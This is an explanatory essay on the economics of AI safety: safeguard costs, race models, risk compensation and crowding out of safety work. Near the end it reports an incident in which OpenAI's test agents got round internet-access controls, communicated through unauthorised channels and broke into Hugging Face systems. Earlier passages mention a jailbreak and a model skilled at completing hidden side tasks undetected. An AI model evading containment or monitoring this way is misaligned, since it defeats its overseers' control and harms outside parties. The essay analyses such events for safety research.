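Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, the difference between their scores measures how much performance a user loses to the safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. Vellum attributes the gap to tasks where the cyber safeguards were triggered. The gap is only about twice the statistical error, so the true loss could be noticeably smaller or larger.

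Fable 5.1 still beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3%. Anthropic could lose some performance to safeguards and keep its lead, much as the leader in Armstrong's race can take extra safety precautions when the runner-up is far behind. The same loss matters more in a close contest. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which the original Fable 5, with its safeguards on, scored 22.0%, just behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%.

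Whether such safeguards pay depends on what the developer would have done without them. Suppose a model stays competitive for six months, and earns 10 a month on general sale or 1 a month if only vetted partners can use it. The safeguards take two months to build, during which the model stays restricted, and they then turn away 5% of general sales. A cautious developer that would have kept the model restricted for all six months earns 6 without the safeguards and 40 with them. A hasty developer that would have released it immediately earns 60 without them and 40 with them. Only the cautious developer therefore has a financial reason to build the safeguards.

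Several labs have behaved like the cautious developer. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Moonshot was closer to the other case when it released Kimi K3 with safeguards that let offensive hacking through.

### How soon rivals caught up with Mythos

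Anthropic's restriction on Mythos kept comparable hacking skill off the open market for a few weeks at most. On 30 April Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had judged GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had passed 52.4%.

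The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute increasingly regards hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a lab can reach Mythos's level without trying to build a hacking model, and one company's restraint protects the public only until another company releases a comparable model.

Open-weight models took longer to become capable of cyberattacks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. In a joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It was still well behind the leading American models at writing exploits.

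By then Anthropic had already withdrawn and restored Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) links the order to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

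When Fable 5 returned, its safeguards limited its usefulness more than before. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes that Opus 4.8 would now also handle some routine coding and debugging. By September Anthropic had made the classifiers more precise, and Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at its launch.

Safeguards like these probably speed up capability growth overall. The April restriction limited Anthropic's sales but did not stop the company from developing stronger models. General release then brought in customers, whose money can pay for more compute. A lab that trusts its filters may also become more willing to build riskier models. However, the safeguards lowered the danger from a release that might have happened anyway, because a comparable rival model was already on sale.

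### Human feedback and the chatbot boom

Some safety work makes a product better, and the usual example is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The original model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this could work for deep-learning systems. They were motivated partly by alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because the method lets people teach a goal they can recognise but can't write down.

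Training on human feedback turned out to be very useful commercially. A language model that has had only its initial training continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For a company that wanted to please users, the safety tax was negative, because the smaller model was more popular and much cheaper to run. That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

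Critics of this work argue that it sped up the race. ChatGPT showed the public and investors what language models could do. The investment that followed paid for larger models, and rival companies rushed to release their own chatbots. On this view, alignment researchers supplied what was needed to turn language model research into an industry, which left less time for safety research.

Christiano replied in early 2023 that the effect on timing was probably small. Labs had other ways to make models helpful, such as training them to imitate good answers, and plenty of commercial reasons to try. He also argued that delay would have had a downside. If labs had left their models' abilities unused, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden jump.

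OpenAI found that raters preferred GPT-3 after it was trained on examples of good answers, and liked it even more after human feedback was added. A usable chatbot therefore did not strictly need human feedback. Without it, some company would probably still have produced something like ChatGPT, but some months later. In Gan's terms, the harm is then those months multiplied by the value of a month. The benefit is the safety research that people could do only once they had working chatbots. Nobody has good figures for either, but a few months may be worth a lot, so the harm could be large even if a similar chatbot would have come anyway.

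Human feedback is one kind of post-training, the work that developers do on a model after its initial training. Bengio and colleagues find that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. But much of today's post-training rewards a model for passing automatic checks rather than for pleasing human raters, so human feedback accounts for only part of these gains.

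### The safety that is left over

The governance researcher Allan Dafoe argues that "safety" in a race model is best understood as a residual, the part that remains after removing everything that also helps a developer win. Under this definition, human feedback counts mostly as performance, even though some of the people who developed it were working on safety. So the fact that every major lab now willingly trains its AI models to be helpful doesn't contradict race models in which competition reduces safety.

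Dafoe was responding to a critic who held, as Tsoy does, that competition can make products safer. The critic blamed any shortfall in safety on externalities, and argued that competition would not produce too little safety if AI endangered only developers and their customers. Dafoe agreed that externalities make a race much worse, but held that a close contest can cause a shortfall by itself, because people will rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up with a rival. Gan's model separates the effects of externalities from those of close competition.

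Defining safety as a residual, the part that doesn't help a lab compete, answers the objection but makes the models' main result less informative, since competitors can be expected to neglect that part. It would be more useful to know how large the residual is, and its size can change. In June 2026 a jailbreak contributed to Anthropic losing nearly three weeks of Fable sales. A lab that expects to lose sales in the same way has a commercial reason to resist jailbreaks, so that work no longer falls entirely within the residual.

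### The race to the top

Anthropic has used the phrase "race to the top" for the hope that a lab can deliberately put pressure on its rivals to match a safety practice by adopting it and doing well commercially. Published safety frameworks fit this idea best. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. But rivals can copy a document much more easily than a delayed release, and companies may not keep the promises in their frameworks when a rival is close behind.

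Some of the pressure to adopt safety measures comes from customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it also announced new safeguards for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that announcing safeguards with a new model could become standard, because greater intelligence alone no longer satisfied buyers. But customers mainly pay to prevent their own losses, as in Tsoy's model, and a bank may dislike a filter that protects someone else's network. Anthropic also stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to help it detect misuse, and some businesses would presumably prefer that it didn't.

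Insurers could in principle reward the safety that customers ignore. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance could do the most good for catastrophes that harm outsiders, where market pressure is too weak. That pressure is weak partly because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a lab worth $10 billion had a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion a year, but the lab's own expected loss would be only $100 million. It would pay at most $50 million a year to halve the risk. An insurer that covered all the damage would have to charge at least $1 billion a year, and could cut the premium by $500 million if the lab halved the risk, ten times what the lab would save by doing so without insurance.

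The lab would not buy the policy voluntarily because, by the same calculation, it would pay $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. Trout, who is affiliated with an AI insurance company, concludes that governments would have to require cover. Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that would cover a few large labs against catastrophes. This could go wrong in well-documented ways. Insured companies may take less care, and insurers have sometimes underpriced a risk to win business.

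Governments can reward a safer developer directly, for example with cheap compute, but that too can reduce safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can concentrate on safety. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals also usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces safety. A government would therefore have to judge how cautious each lab is, and labs would have an incentive to exaggerate their caution.

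Even a successful race to the top does not necessarily slow AI development. It slows development if the extra safety work takes staff and compute away from capability research. But if safer products sell better, a lab may be able to pay for more safety work and more capability research.

### Whether capability brings safety with it

Outside rewards would matter less if stronger models were generally safer, because labs would then produce safety by competing. Recent releases suggest this is true of some kinds of safety. Between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, the share of false claims on Moonshot's stress test fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. But over the same upgrade, the score for exploiting software flaws rose from 33.3% to 81%, despite the cuts to the training data.

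Anthropic's September models are similarly uneven. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a test of scientific computing work, more than double Fable 5's 24.7%. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Overall, it showed misaligned behaviour less often than Mythos 5, but slightly more often than the less capable Opus 5.

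Other results got worse. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and was less honest under pressure. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing a hidden side task without being detected, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

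Two companies' releases are weak evidence for a general rule, and neither company designed its tests to answer this question. Still, a paying customer would notice most of the clear improvements, such as fewer false claims and fewer ignored instructions. The skills and weaknesses that grew mostly endanger outsiders or make the model harder to oversee, and Dafoe's definition leaves those risks in the residual.

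## Risk compensation: when safer technology is pushed harder

The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 made each request to the model less dangerous and also led Anthropic to open the model to the public. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a safety measure has made each unit of activity safer. The best-known research concerns cars, and economists have argued about the size of the effect for fifty years.

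### What drivers did with safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined the trend in deaths and concluded that the rules had not reduced them. The data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians had died, and that non-fatal accidents had become more common, as would be expected if drivers go faster when they feel better protected.

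A simple way to express the effect is the offset, the share of the expected safety gain that changes in behaviour use up:

offset = 1 − (actual fall in risk ÷ fall in risk with behaviour unchanged)

Peltzman's estimate was close to 100%. An offset above 100% means that the measure backfired.

Several later studies of the same rules found a much smaller offset. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted Peltzman's result with earlier research in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little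 or no offsetting. The effect on pedestrian deaths is also disputed. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), which used data on 236,000 vehicles, linked the standards to somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists.

*50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, credits the agency's vehicle standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Analysts mostly produce such estimates by starting from the crashes that happened and calculating how many more people would have died without the safety equipment. This method doesn't account for any crashes that happened only because drivers felt protected.

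Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied individual drivers instead of national totals. Their sample covered 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get these devices, so a study that ignores who buys them may attribute the effects of a driver's caution to the airbag. After allowing for this, Winston and his co-authors found that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips. They could not observe speeds, so the evidence for this inference is indirect. The sample also contained only 32 accidents with at least a possible injury, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

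Results for newer devices are similarly mixed. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) matched Israeli speeding tickets from 2018 to car models, covering 2.6 million cars. Models with systems that warn of lane drift, a close vehicle ahead or a pedestrian collected roughly 11% to 14% more tickets than similar models without them. But when they used parking tickets as a sign of general disregard for rules, the effect remained only among drivers prone to violations. For bicycle helmets, the review *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* concludes that the protection probably outweighs any change in behaviour.

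For ordinary road users, riskier behavior probably offsets only part of the benefit of safer technology. An offset of zero is hard to believe, since drivers would surely slow down if a metal spike on the steering wheel pointed at their chests. The offset may be larger for AI labs, because they may gain far more from extra speed than the few minutes a driver saves.

### One lab with no rivals

Philip Trammell, an economist, shows in *Notes on risk compensation* that a lab can use up a safety gain even without competitors. In the model, people outside the lab do an amount of safety work, *S*, and the lab then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. The system either causes a catastrophe at once or proves safe. The lab's expected value is

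*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The first factor is the probability of survival, which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The second is how much the lab values survival. To the lab, a catastrophe is worth 0, life without the system is worth *k*, and each unit of capability adds 1.

A small increase in *C* raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the first at a rate of 1/*S*. The lab goes on adding capability until the two rates are equal, which happens when

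*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is below *k*, the lab deploys nothing. Otherwise, putting its chosen level of deployment into the survival formula gives a probability of *e*^(−1 + *k*/*S*).

Suppose first that *k* is 0, meaning the lab regards life without AI as no better than a catastrophe. The probability of survival is then *e*^(−1), or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If *S* doubles, the lab doubles *C*, so the offset is exactly 100%.

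When *k* is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, more safety work lowers the probability of survival. Take *k* = 1. At *S* = 1 the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. At *S* = 2 it chooses a capability of 1, and the probability of survival is 61%. At *S* = 4 it chooses a capability of 3, and the probability falls to 47%. If the lab had stayed at a capability of 1, the second doubling of safety work would have raised the probability from 61% to 78%. The lab's increase in capability offsets about 180% of that gain.

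The reason is that the lab already has something to lose. To restore the balance between the two rates after *S* doubles, *C* + *k* has to double. When *C* and *k* are both 1, their sum must go from 2 to 4, and since *k* can't change, *C* has to triple. Capability therefore grows faster than safety. (If the lab thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe, *k* would be negative and safety work would raise survival.)

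The lab's choice is correct by its own values, since its expected value rises from about 1.2 at *S* = 2 to about 1.9 at *S* = 4. The added capability is worth more to it than the lost safety. Other people may have more to lose. For someone who values capability as the lab does but values life without that capability at 10, the same change lowers expected value from about 6.7 to 6.1. Both are well below the 10 this person had when the lab deployed nothing.

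Trammell compares safety work with a better way of growing carrots, where carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. If a government funds the better method, carrots become cheaper and people will probably buy more of them, but they may or may not buy more potatoes. The result doesn't depend on the exact formula. If the probability of survival is instead 1 − *C*²/*S*, so that the first small steps in capability carry almost no danger, a lab with *k* = 0 chooses a survival probability of two-thirds whatever *S* is.

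### Why flying became safer

The lab in this model can always gain by adding capability. In practice there is some level beyond which more capability would not be worth its cost even if it were perfectly safe. Suppose that level is 3, with *k* still at 1:

| Safety work, *S* | Capability, no limit | Survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
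| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

Up to *S* = 4, the limit makes no difference. Beyond that, the lab has no use for more capability, so all further safety work goes into survival. As safety work increases, survival first falls and then rises.

Aircraft seem to have gone through both phases. Trammell argues that if planes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer planes would crash than do now. Early improvements made flying worthwhile and so exposed more people to its dangers. Later improvements made each flight much less likely to crash, because airlines had little to gain from taking more risks in response. By doing so, they could offer passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved on the safety video.

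Stock-car racing is different because a driver who goes only slightly faster may win. Trammell reports especially strong evidence from NASCAR, the main American series, that riskier driving offsets much of the benefit of safety measures. An AI lab with a rival close behind is more like a racing driver than an airline.

### How much labs are holding back

A commenter on Trammell's post objected that AI labs were not showing any meaningful restraint. If a lab already builds and releases everything it can, extra safety cannot lead it to build or release more, so none of the safety benefit is offset. Trammell largely agreed that this was true at the time, but expected restraint to become more common as systems became more valuable and more dangerous.

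Anthropic's restriction on Claude Mythos Preview shows that safety concerns were holding back at least one lab's releases. There is less evidence that they were holding back development. Risk compensation is therefore probably stronger today in what labs release than in how fast they train new models.

Labs also respond to the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. Suppose *k* is 1 and *S* is 4, but the lab believes *S* is 8. It chooses a capability of 7 instead of 3, which lowers the true probability of survival from 47% to 17%. A constant error like this doesn't change whether safety work helps or backfires, but the offset grows if the lab overestimates how much each new piece of safety work achieves.

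Tests that reveal danger have the opposite effect. If an evaluation convinced this lab that *S* was really 4, the lab would reduce capability to 3 and survival would rise to 47%, even though the technology was no safer. For a similar reason, Trammell sees less risk of compensation in safety work that protects the moderately capable systems a lab would deploy anyway. Work that mainly protects the most capable systems is more likely to tempt a lab to deploy one it would have held back.

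### Two labs and one prize

A lab with rivals has another reason to trade a safety gain for capability. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this, and the group Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive web tool. The model uses a curve that shows the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer than before. But each company can also give up some of the new safety for better performance and a better chance of beating its rivals. When they all do so, the entire safety gain can disappear.

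Suppose Trammell's formula is extended to two labs competing for one prize worth 1, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability. Survival depends on that combined capability divided by *S*, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. When both labs have capability *C*, a small increase by one lab raises its chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2*C*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. These rates are equal when each lab chooses a capability of *S*/2. Combined capability then equals *S*, so survival is 37% at every level of safety work.

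At *S* = 2 each lab has a capability of 1 and an expected payoff of 0.18, half of the 37% chance of survival. If both kept their capability at 0.1, each would still win half the time, but survival would be 90% and each lab's expected payoff would be 0.45. Doubling *S* leaves their payoffs at 0.18. The lone lab got something it wanted in exchange for the lost safety, but these two lose all of it to a contest in which their efforts cancel out. Only customers who survive and benefit from the more capable systems are better off.

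Now suppose neither lab can exceed a capability of 2. When *S* rises from 2 to 4, both labs raise their capability from 1 to 2, which cancels the safety gain and leaves survival at 37%. When *S* rises from 4 to 8, both would like to reach 4 but can't, so the doubling has its full effect and survival rises to 61%.

The model by Trager and co-authors also includes companies that are already at the performance limit, where any further improvement would be prohibitively expensive. These companies can't trade added safety for performance, so a safety improvement always reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are likely to be at the limit. If companies are already fairly careful, a small safety improvement may just encourage them to be less careful, and only a large one is sure to help.

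This assumes that the safety research does not move the limit itself. If researchers can also use insights from that research to build stronger systems, as may have happened with human feedback, some risk compensation returns.

In the model, a safety improvement can backfire outright only if it applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination of assumptions highly unlikely in practice.

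### States that could have waited

Safety improvements backfire more easily when competitors can wait. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge grows by chance through three levels, and a state at the top level can use the technology without danger. Until then, it can wait, deploy the strongest version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which again measures enmity and is always below 1.

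Suppose two states are both at the middle level, with an enmity of 0.3 and the settings from Stafford and his co-authors' charts. An attempt with the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a 45% chance of winning and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. An attempt with the strongest version has only a 5% chance of achieving nothing. If the strongest version has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, both states can settle on the weaker one, and the overall risk that the race ends in disaster is about 9%.

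Suppose safety research then cuts the danger of the strongest version from 25% to 15%. Each state now has a reason to deploy it before the other does, and the overall risk rises to about 16%. If the states had not changed their behaviour, the research would not have changed the risk, because neither was using the version it improved. The research would have to cut the strongest version's danger to below about 8% to make the race safer than it was at the start.

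When one state is ahead and the strongest version's danger is below about 17%, both states always deploy the strongest version they have. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind holds off. Above 20%, there is one in which the leader holds off too. A safety improvement that brings the danger below either threshold can therefore increase the overall risk.

Enmity between states tends to raise the risk of disaster, as in Armstrong's race, but it also makes safety research more reliable at reducing that risk. Bitter enemies will deploy the strongest version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer reduces the risk directly. Friendlier states are more likely to be holding back, and a partial improvement in safety can end their restraint. Safety gains last best when competitors had little caution to give up, as with the companies at their performance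 limit.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a safety result until the work has made a powerful weapon much safer. Another option is to improve a weaker version, so that states choose it over the stronger one. This advice depends on a model in which states choose between only a few versions of a technology. If there were many versions, states would probably change their behaviour gradually instead of suddenly at a threshold, so a small safety improvement would be less likely to cause a large increase in risk.

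### The size of the offset in a three-lab race

Gan puts numbers on the offset for the three-lab race described earlier. Gan raises the safety yield, the amount of safety knowledge that a month of research adds, and lets the labs choose again what share of their compute goes to capability research:

| Safety yield | Risk if speed stayed the same | Capability share labs choose | Resulting risk | Offset |
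|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% | 29% |

The labs speed up because a month of extra learning now has less danger to remove, so delay is worth less to them. They still keep at least about two-thirds of the safety gain, partly because extra research compute has a limited effect on their speed. Raising it from 50% to 95% shortens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 14.6. At twice the baseline yield, the labs have reached the maximum, and the offset is smaller than at 1.5 times. This is a mild version of what happens to companies at a performance limit.

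Gan also finds that labs go faster when safety research is less productive, because they learn so little by waiting that it hardly seems worthwhile. At three-quarters of the baseline yield, they put 95% of their compute into capability research, and the risk is 89%. If the yield rose to the baseline and the labs kept their speed, the risk would fall to about 81%. But they would also cut capability research to 50% of their compute, which brings the risk down to 75%. The offset is negative because better safety research gave the labs a reason to wait. Whether a safety measure speeds up a race can therefore depend on whether it mainly makes speed less dangerous or delay more useful.

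Gan also tests a larger safety budget. If every lab has to spend 10% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the capability share rises from 50% to 59% and the risk falls from 75% to 67.5%. At a safety share of 25%, the capability share rises to 75% and the risk falls to 53.6%. Interpolating between Gan's figures suggests that the risk in this last case would have been about 46% if labs had not sped up, so the speed-up again seems to offset roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk.

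At that point the two kinds of research use all of the compute, leaving none for customers. Gan's labs can stop serving customers because revenue during the takeoff doesn't count in their payoff. Real labs have to keep serving them, so they have less room to accelerate, and the true offset could be smaller. But real labs might also respond to safer technology by cutting their own safety work, an effect called crowding out. Gan's model excludes this, so the true offset could instead be larger.

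Labs compensate somewhat even without a race. When the safety yield rises to 1.25 times the baseline, labs under a common rule raise their capability share from 0.06% to 0.22%, and their risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. It can make sense to use somewhat more of a technology that has become safer. Competition has a far larger effect on the level of risk. With a safety share of 25%, labs under a common rule face a risk of 4.1%, compared with 53.6% for labs that race.

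### Which assumptions decide the result

The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how much room labs have to speed up and what holds them back.

| Offset | Assumptions that produce it | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The measure makes waiting more useful | Gan's labs, when the yield rises from a low level |
| None | Labs already build and release all they can | Trammell's lab at its limit |
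| Partial | Labs can go faster, but have limited room to do so | Gan's labs at higher yields; probably most drivers |
| Full | Safety work reduces the danger of all capability in proportion, and labs think a catastrophe no worse than the alternative | Trammell's lab with *k* = 0; two labs with one prize |
| More than full | Labs were holding back and had something to lose, and the technology is still dangerous after the measure | Trammell's lab with *k* = 1; the two states |

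A lab can belong in different rows for different measures. When a model is already on general sale, the lab is holding back little activity that a better filter would allow, so most of the filter's benefit should last. A filter that leads a lab to release a model it had kept back is more likely to backfire, especially if no rival was about to sell something similar.

### What researchers could measure

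Trammell knew of no attempt to measure the offset for AI. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how much a measure reduced risk and how much it would have reduced risk if the lab had changed nothing else. Nobody can observe the second figure, or the probability of a catastrophe. But a lab would compensate through decisions, several of which leave records.

The most direct evidence would be a lab's release decisions. Researchers could compare the capability of its best internal model with that of its best public one, and record the time between the end of each model's training and its general release. If that time shortens after the lab adopts a new safeguard, or if the lab starts releasing models with test results that would previously have blocked release, it is probably offsetting some of the safety gain by taking more risk. How the lab divides compute between safety and capability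 research would show whether it was also speeding up development.

Measures of misuse should count total harm as well as harm per use. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, but the release it makes possible leads to 50 times as many of them. Each request is 20 times less likely to succeed, yet 2.5 times as many succeed. If the company published only the filter's success rate, this would look like a clear improvement.

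Comparisons between labs need to account for which labs adopt a safeguard, as Winston and colleagues did with drivers. Cautious labs are probably the first to adopt one, and they would have had fewer accidents anyway. It would be better to follow the same lab before and after it adopts a measure, and to compare the change with the change over the same months at labs that did not adopt it. With so few frontier labs, one unusual release could still distort the result.

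Researchers would also have to wait. Trammell points out that a scientist who sees no acceleration a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little, because labs need time to use the result and build something more ambitious. The delay is valuable because if labs take two years to use up a safety improvement, the risk is lower for those two years, even if the offset eventually reaches 100%.

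## Fewer visible failures and less pressure for safety

When others make AI safer, a lab may push the technology harder while still doing as much safety work as before. It can also respond by doing less safety work itself. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who want their money and careers to do the most good), describes two ways this could happen. It argues that labs do only as much safety work as their business needs, and that demand for safety falls when people see fewer failures.

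### How outside work replaces a lab's own

Even a company that cares only about profit has reason to pay for safety work, which protects its brand and prevents harm that would lead to lawsuits or regulation. It keeps paying until another dollar would earn more if spent on capability. If outsiders do some of the safety work, the company reaches that point after spending less of its own money. This fall in a developer's own safety effort is called crowding out.

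Suppose a lab's business needs 100 units of safety work. If a charity supplies 20 units of the same work, the lab pays for 80 and the total stays at 100. The lab can spend what it saved on capability. If only 5 of the charity's 20 units protect the lab's business, the lab still pays for 95 and the total rises to 115.

The author concludes that commercially useful safety work has roughly no impact, whether a charity funds it or a lab employee does it in place of someone the lab would otherwise have hired. The effect could be slightly negative, because the lab probably spends the money it saves on racing other labs, and published research saves money for every lab that uses it. The author thinks this harm is small because labs' safety budgets are small, and still wants people who care about catastrophe to work on safety inside labs, because they may object when a company hides a problem instead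 of fixing it to improve its test scores.

Outside safety work fully crowds out a lab's own only if it is a close substitute. If a free tool made a lab's safety staff twice as productive, the lab might cut the team, or it might keep everyone and get twice as much safety work done. And some work, such as giving an independent opinion on a lab's accident, loses its value if the lab does it alone.

### Warnings as a thermostat

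The awareness argument would apply even if outsiders funded work that no lab would have paid for. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, which leads to more safety effort. That effort reduces visible failures, so awareness falls, and then effort does too. The author compares this to a thermostat that can react late and overshoot.

The more strongly people react to visible failures, the more of any added safety effort this feedback cancels. Suppose there would be 12 visible failures a year without any safety effort, each unit of effort prevents one, and labs supply one unit for every failure the public sees. Labs settle at 6 units, and the public sees 6 failures. If a charity adds 4 units, the labs drop to 4, and the public sees 4 failures. Total effort rises by only 2 units, so the feedback cancels half of the charity's contribution. If labs supplied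 two units for each visible failure, it would cancel two-thirds.

The feedback cancels the whole benefit of the charity's work only if the public tolerates a fixed number of failures. If people were content with 6 a year, labs would respond to the charity's 4 units of effort by cutting their own from 6 to 2. The conclusion that such work "may be mostly useless" therefore requires a stronger reaction than the feedback alone implies, and nobody has measured that reaction.

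Hiding failures is worse than preventing them. Suppose the charity's work conceals 4 failures a year instead of stopping them. The public again sees 4 and labs again supply 4 units, but the true number of failures rises from 6 to 8. The author similarly worries that if AI systems only pretend to behave well, effort would settle at a level that looked adequate but wasn't.

### The Hugging Face incident

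The author's main example is an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

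OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to internal tests of hacking skill. The models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents (separate running copies of the models) rarely gave up on these unsolved tasks. They shared discoveries through unauthorised channels and searched other companies' systems for answers. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

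OpenAI had missed smaller warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which fixed part of the problem and removed its most visible symptom. But the leaders of that response did not understand what the agents had been doing. Tests resumed, and within days the agents were reaching the internet again.

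OpenAI already had better protection than it used in these tests. It later found that the setup and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The weaker protection in internal tests fits the commercial argument, since customers have no direct stake in those tests, but OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

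### What the labs changed

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

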